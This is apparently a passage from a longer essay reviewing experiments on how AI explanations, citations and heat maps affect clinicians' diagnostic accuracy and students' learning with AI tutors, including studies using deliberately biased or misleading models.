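Many language-model systems now cite sources for their answers. A citation is closer to what Clancey called support than to a reasoning trace, because it gives a reason to believe the answer without showing how the program reached it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians use such citations. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then writes an answer with links to what it found.

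Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether any source supported the answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer in 93 of 121 cases if a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, and in 17 of 50 if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases if a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, and in 23 of 25 if none did.

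Relying on the citations was reasonable, because CORA was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most raters found support and on 66 per cent of the others. But it is hard to drop a usually reasonable habit when an occasional answer is wrong. The study can't show that the citations caused the physicians to change their minds, because every physician saw citations and judged for themselves whether they supported the answer. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately.

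*AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors.

### The people who most need an explanation

In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior nurse said that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff. Experiments suggest that people with less knowledge are also easier to mislead.

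In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 10 of them. They randomly varied what came with the AI's answers.

| What came with the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
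|---|---|---|
| Only its confidence | +8.6 points | -14.6 points |
| A Grad-CAM map of influential regions | +9.5 | -15.3 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | -17.0 |
| An explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | -21.1 |

The more an explanation helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong, as one would expect if explanations work by persuading people. Compared with the AI's answer alone, the written explanation improved results by 4.8 points when the AI was right and worsened them by 6.5 points when it was wrong. On these figures, the explanation does more good than harm on average if the AI is right more than about 58 per cent of the time, although this average gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and an unnecessary visit to the doctor.

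The written explanations rarely described signs that were not there. In one case the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation given was that the mole's two halves did not match. Such signs were often partly present or hard to see, and a reader without medical training could not tell how much they mattered.

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong advice from the AI barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and the researchers conclude that expertise protected them. But without help, the physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5 per cent of cases, so they had few right answers to lose, and replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's would not change their accuracy. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that physicians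 did best with no explanation, but the 8-point lead over the group with written explanations could easily be due to chance (p = .27). The written explanations did help physicians match their confidence more closely to their accuracy.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. When radiologists reading mammograms saw a wrong suggestion that they believed came from an AI, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. That experiment did not test explanations, but *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that did, with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and correct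 ones did not improve them significantly compared with no explanation.

One possible remedy is to have people commit to a decision before they see the AI's answer, as physicians had to do with Miller's ATTENDING in the 1980s. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu as saying that people became more deferential when the AI's recommendation came first, especially physicians who saw written explanations. The evidence for this is thin. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were wrong on every case the AI got wrong, which includes people who would have missed those cases anyway. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which suggestions improved diagnoses only if they came before physicians had formed their own ideas.

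### An explanation that exposed the fault

In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in which the explanations showed what was wrong with the AI advice. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the advice came from deliberately biased models, and half of the participants also saw image explanations highlighting the regions the model had used.

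Without AI, the participants were right 73.0 per cent of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The explanations may therefore have reduced the loss by about 2 points, but the result is also compatible with a reduction of 7 points or a slight increase.

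The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the highlighted regions clearly showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians saw a coloured patch over a bone and had to work out for themselves that the model was using the patient's age. In Davis's session with TEIRESIAS, the expert could find the fault because the program stated each rule in medical terms.

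Image explanations have added little in some other tests. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, a further gain that could be due to chance. The review rated eight studies, or 15.7 per cent of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias.

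In other studies, explanations have helped. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were right 79.9 per cent of the time with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations as well. With explanations, 34 of them did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations improved a combined measure of how often clinicians accepted correct recommendations and rejected wrong ones, as the Stanford group would have hoped.

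### Should hospitals test the model or explain the case?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods cannot reassure a physician about an individual patient. A heat map may highlight the right part of an X-ray without showing what the model responded to there, and physicians tend to assume it was what they would have looked for themselves. The explanation may also be wrong, and a physician cannot tell this from the screen. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore oppose requiring explanations and want hospitals to rely on thorough validation, in which the model is tested on many patients, including patients from other hospitals.

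The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, does recommend using explanations to audit systems for flaws and biases. An engineer who looks at a thousand maps and finds bone highlighted in most of the oldest patients has a good chance of spotting the problem that Jabbour's clinicians, who each saw a few patients, missed. Babic and colleagues gave a related warning in *Science* in 2021. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they said that explanations added afterwards give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model.

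The experiments with biased models and misleading explanations mostly support this position, but there are several objections to it. Validation measures how a model does on average, and a particular patient may be an exception. It can also miss a serious fault, such as the Pittsburgh rule about asthma, which researchers found by reading a model. The asthma example is an argument for interpretable models, however, and Ghassemi and colleagues were mainly criticising explanations of models that nobody can read.

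Some ethicists go further and argue that a less accurate but interpretable model may sometimes be better for patients than a more accurate black box, because what matters is the decision the physician makes with the model's help. This can be true in some cases, but a hospital can check it only by comparing how patients fare with each model.

Explanations need to be validated too. If a hospital shows its physicians a chain of thought or a list of citations, these become part of the system, and testing the model alone won't show whether they lead physicians to give up correct diagnoses. The hospital could validate the whole system by giving physicians the same advice with and without explanations, and including enough wrong advice to see how they respond. On this view, validation and explanation are compatible, although an explanation that fails such a test should be removed.

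### When physicians stop checking every case

The responsibility argument of the 1980s assumed that a physician would decide about each patient. An AI could instead prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician might approve every prescription at first, later review each one only after the patient has received it, and eventually check only a sample.

Each stage calls for a different explanation. The physician who approves a prescription needs to know quickly why this drug suits this patient, as ONCOCIN's users did. A reviewer who reads the decision later needs a record of what the patient reported and how the AI used it. Someone who sees only a sample of decisions needs to know which kinds of patient the AI handles badly, so that the sample includes enough of them.

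In the last stage, the patient may usually be the only person who reads an explanation before treatment starts. Patients may not know enough to judge the choice of drug, but they can notice a factual error, such as a missing allergy. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current ideas of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. The results for participants without medical training in the melanoma experiment suggest that a fluent explanation written for patients could reassure them when it should not.

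### Showing students what the tutor believes about them

Teaching programs have long kept a student model, an estimate of what the student knows, but early ones such as GUIDON mostly did not show it to students. An open learner model shows students this estimate, for example as a bar for each skill.

One common way to compute such an estimate is Bayesian knowledge tracing. Suppose a tutor puts the chance that a pupil can add fractions at 40 per cent. (These figures are invented.) A pupil who has the skill still slips 10 per cent of the time, and one who lacks it guesses correctly 20 per cent of the time. If the pupil gets the next problem right, the chance that they have the skill becomes

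(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75.

The tutor then allows for a 10 per cent chance that a pupil who lacked the skill learned it from the problem, which brings the estimate to 0.775. A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to about 0.17. The pupil can see that the bar rose and which answer moved it. If the tutor also uses this estimate to choose the next problem, the bar is a faithful explanation of part of that choice.

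Students may know things the tutor doesn't, such as that a right answer was a lucky guess, and some systems let them change the tutor's estimate of what they know. In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) mention anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutor more when they could not change its estimate. They also cite early results in which open learner models helped students learn algebra and assess their own abilities.

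A language model has no such bar unless its developers add a separate student model. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) argues that language models can to some extent predict whether a student will get the next task right, but cannot produce stable probabilities of mastery across all skills, even after extra training. If a student asks a language-model tutor what they still need to learn, it can write a plausible assessment, but may give a different one the next day for no good reason.

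### A tutor that explained its hints

An open learner model shows a tutor's estimates about a student, but not necessarily the reasons for the tutor's actions. Conati and colleagues added fuller explanations to a tutor that teaches university students an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, in which each choice limits the others. An example is scheduling exams so that no student has two at once. The tutor tracks how students use its tools and gives hints, such as suggesting that they use the Reset button less.

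The tutor's rules came from the records of 110 earlier students. A program had grouped students who behaved and learned in similar ways, then found which habits were typical of each group. In one example, a student's habits match rules with a total weight of 432 out of 1,383 for the group that learned less, a score of .31, and 0 out of 376 for the group that learned more, a score of 0, so the tutor gives a hint. Three hints apply, with rankings of 98, 87 and 18, and the tutor chooses the one ranked highest, about the Reset button.

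A student who clicked on "Why am I delivered this hint?" could read up to six pages about this reasoning, including the scores. The explanations were faithful but incomplete. The designers left out how the program had grouped the earlier students because it was too complicated. Like the Pittsburgh rule about asthma, the rules describe correlations, so a student could learn that people who reset often tended to learn less, but not whether resetting was the cause.

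In the experiment, 47 students received hints, 30 of them with explanations available. Conati and colleagues compared the 24 who opened the explanations with the 17 who had none. Those who read explanations trusted the tutor more to give appropriate hints, found the hints more helpful and were more willing to use them again. But they did not learn significantly more, achieving 49 per cent of the possible gain against 45 per cent for the other group, and they did not report a significantly better understanding of why they got the hints. The explanations helped students accept the hints but had no clear effect on understanding or learning. Even the effect on trust is a little uncertain, because leaving out the six students who never opened an explanation may have removed some who cared least for the hints.

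*AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) notes that researchers often call explainability a crucial prerequisite for trust in AI systems. Trust is useful in a classroom only if the student learns more, and here trust rose without a measurable gain in learning.

The results also varied with the students' traits. Students who enjoy demanding thinking spent longer on the explanations. Good readers found the hints less confusing with explanations, while weaker readers found them more confusing. Less conscientious students seemed to learn more with explanations, while more conscientious students seemed to learn less. That last result may be due to chance, since the researchers tested 11 traits one at a time. Even if none of the traits mattered, there would be about a 43 per cent chance that at least one would look significant.

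### Explanations that appear without asking

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, followed up these results with students who scored low on both conscientiousness and enjoyment of demanding thinking. For 20 of them, the first page of the explanation appeared beside each hint. The other 16 had to click a button to see it, and 9 never did. Some of these 9 had not noticed the button, and others saw no need for an explanation.

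The students who got explanations automatically achieved about 70 per cent of the possible gain, against 20 per cent for the others. This fits Gregor and Benbasat's advice from 1999 to show explanations without waiting for a request. But the difference is so large that the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the result. Students typically spent only about 12 seconds per hint on the first page, and the two students in the other group who read the most learned very little. The experiment included only students with these traits, so it tested automatic display rather than personalisation. Automatic explanations might have had the same effect on other students.

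These explanations were about the tutor's behaviour, and neither experiment tested explanations of the subject itself.

### Do language-model tutors teach by explaining?

Language-model tutors can explain almost any school subject in several ways, which no early tutor could do. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and finds many evaluations of how well such tutors appear to teach, but much less evidence on whether students learn more, and less still on whether they remember what they learned or can apply it to new problems. The studies with students suggest that these tutors can help, depending on how the lesson is structured, how engaged the students are and how researchers measure learning.

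A trial of a whole tutor shows little about its explanations, because the tutor may also choose tasks, check answers and let students ask questions. Students might learn more because they get extra practice, or less because they let the tutor do their work. In 1974 Collins could find the source of SCHOLAR's advantage only because he changed one part of the program at a time. Comparable experiments on the explanations in language-model tutors are hard to find.

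*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a randomised trial in British classrooms in which human tutors supervised messages from LearnLM, a language model for teaching. After help on one unit from the supervised AI, students answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent after help from a human tutor alone and 56.2 per cent after a fixed hint. The uncertainty ranges for the first two figures overlap, and the trial did not separate the effect of explanations from that of the rest of the conversation.

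The tutors' comments give some idea of what the supervision added. One tutor had learned new ways of explaining things from the AI's messages, but also overrode the AI quite often because students had become frustrated and lost all interest in the question. Designers of the first coaching programs had worried about the moment when a student needs an answer more than another question, and in this trial a human tutor could notice it and step in.
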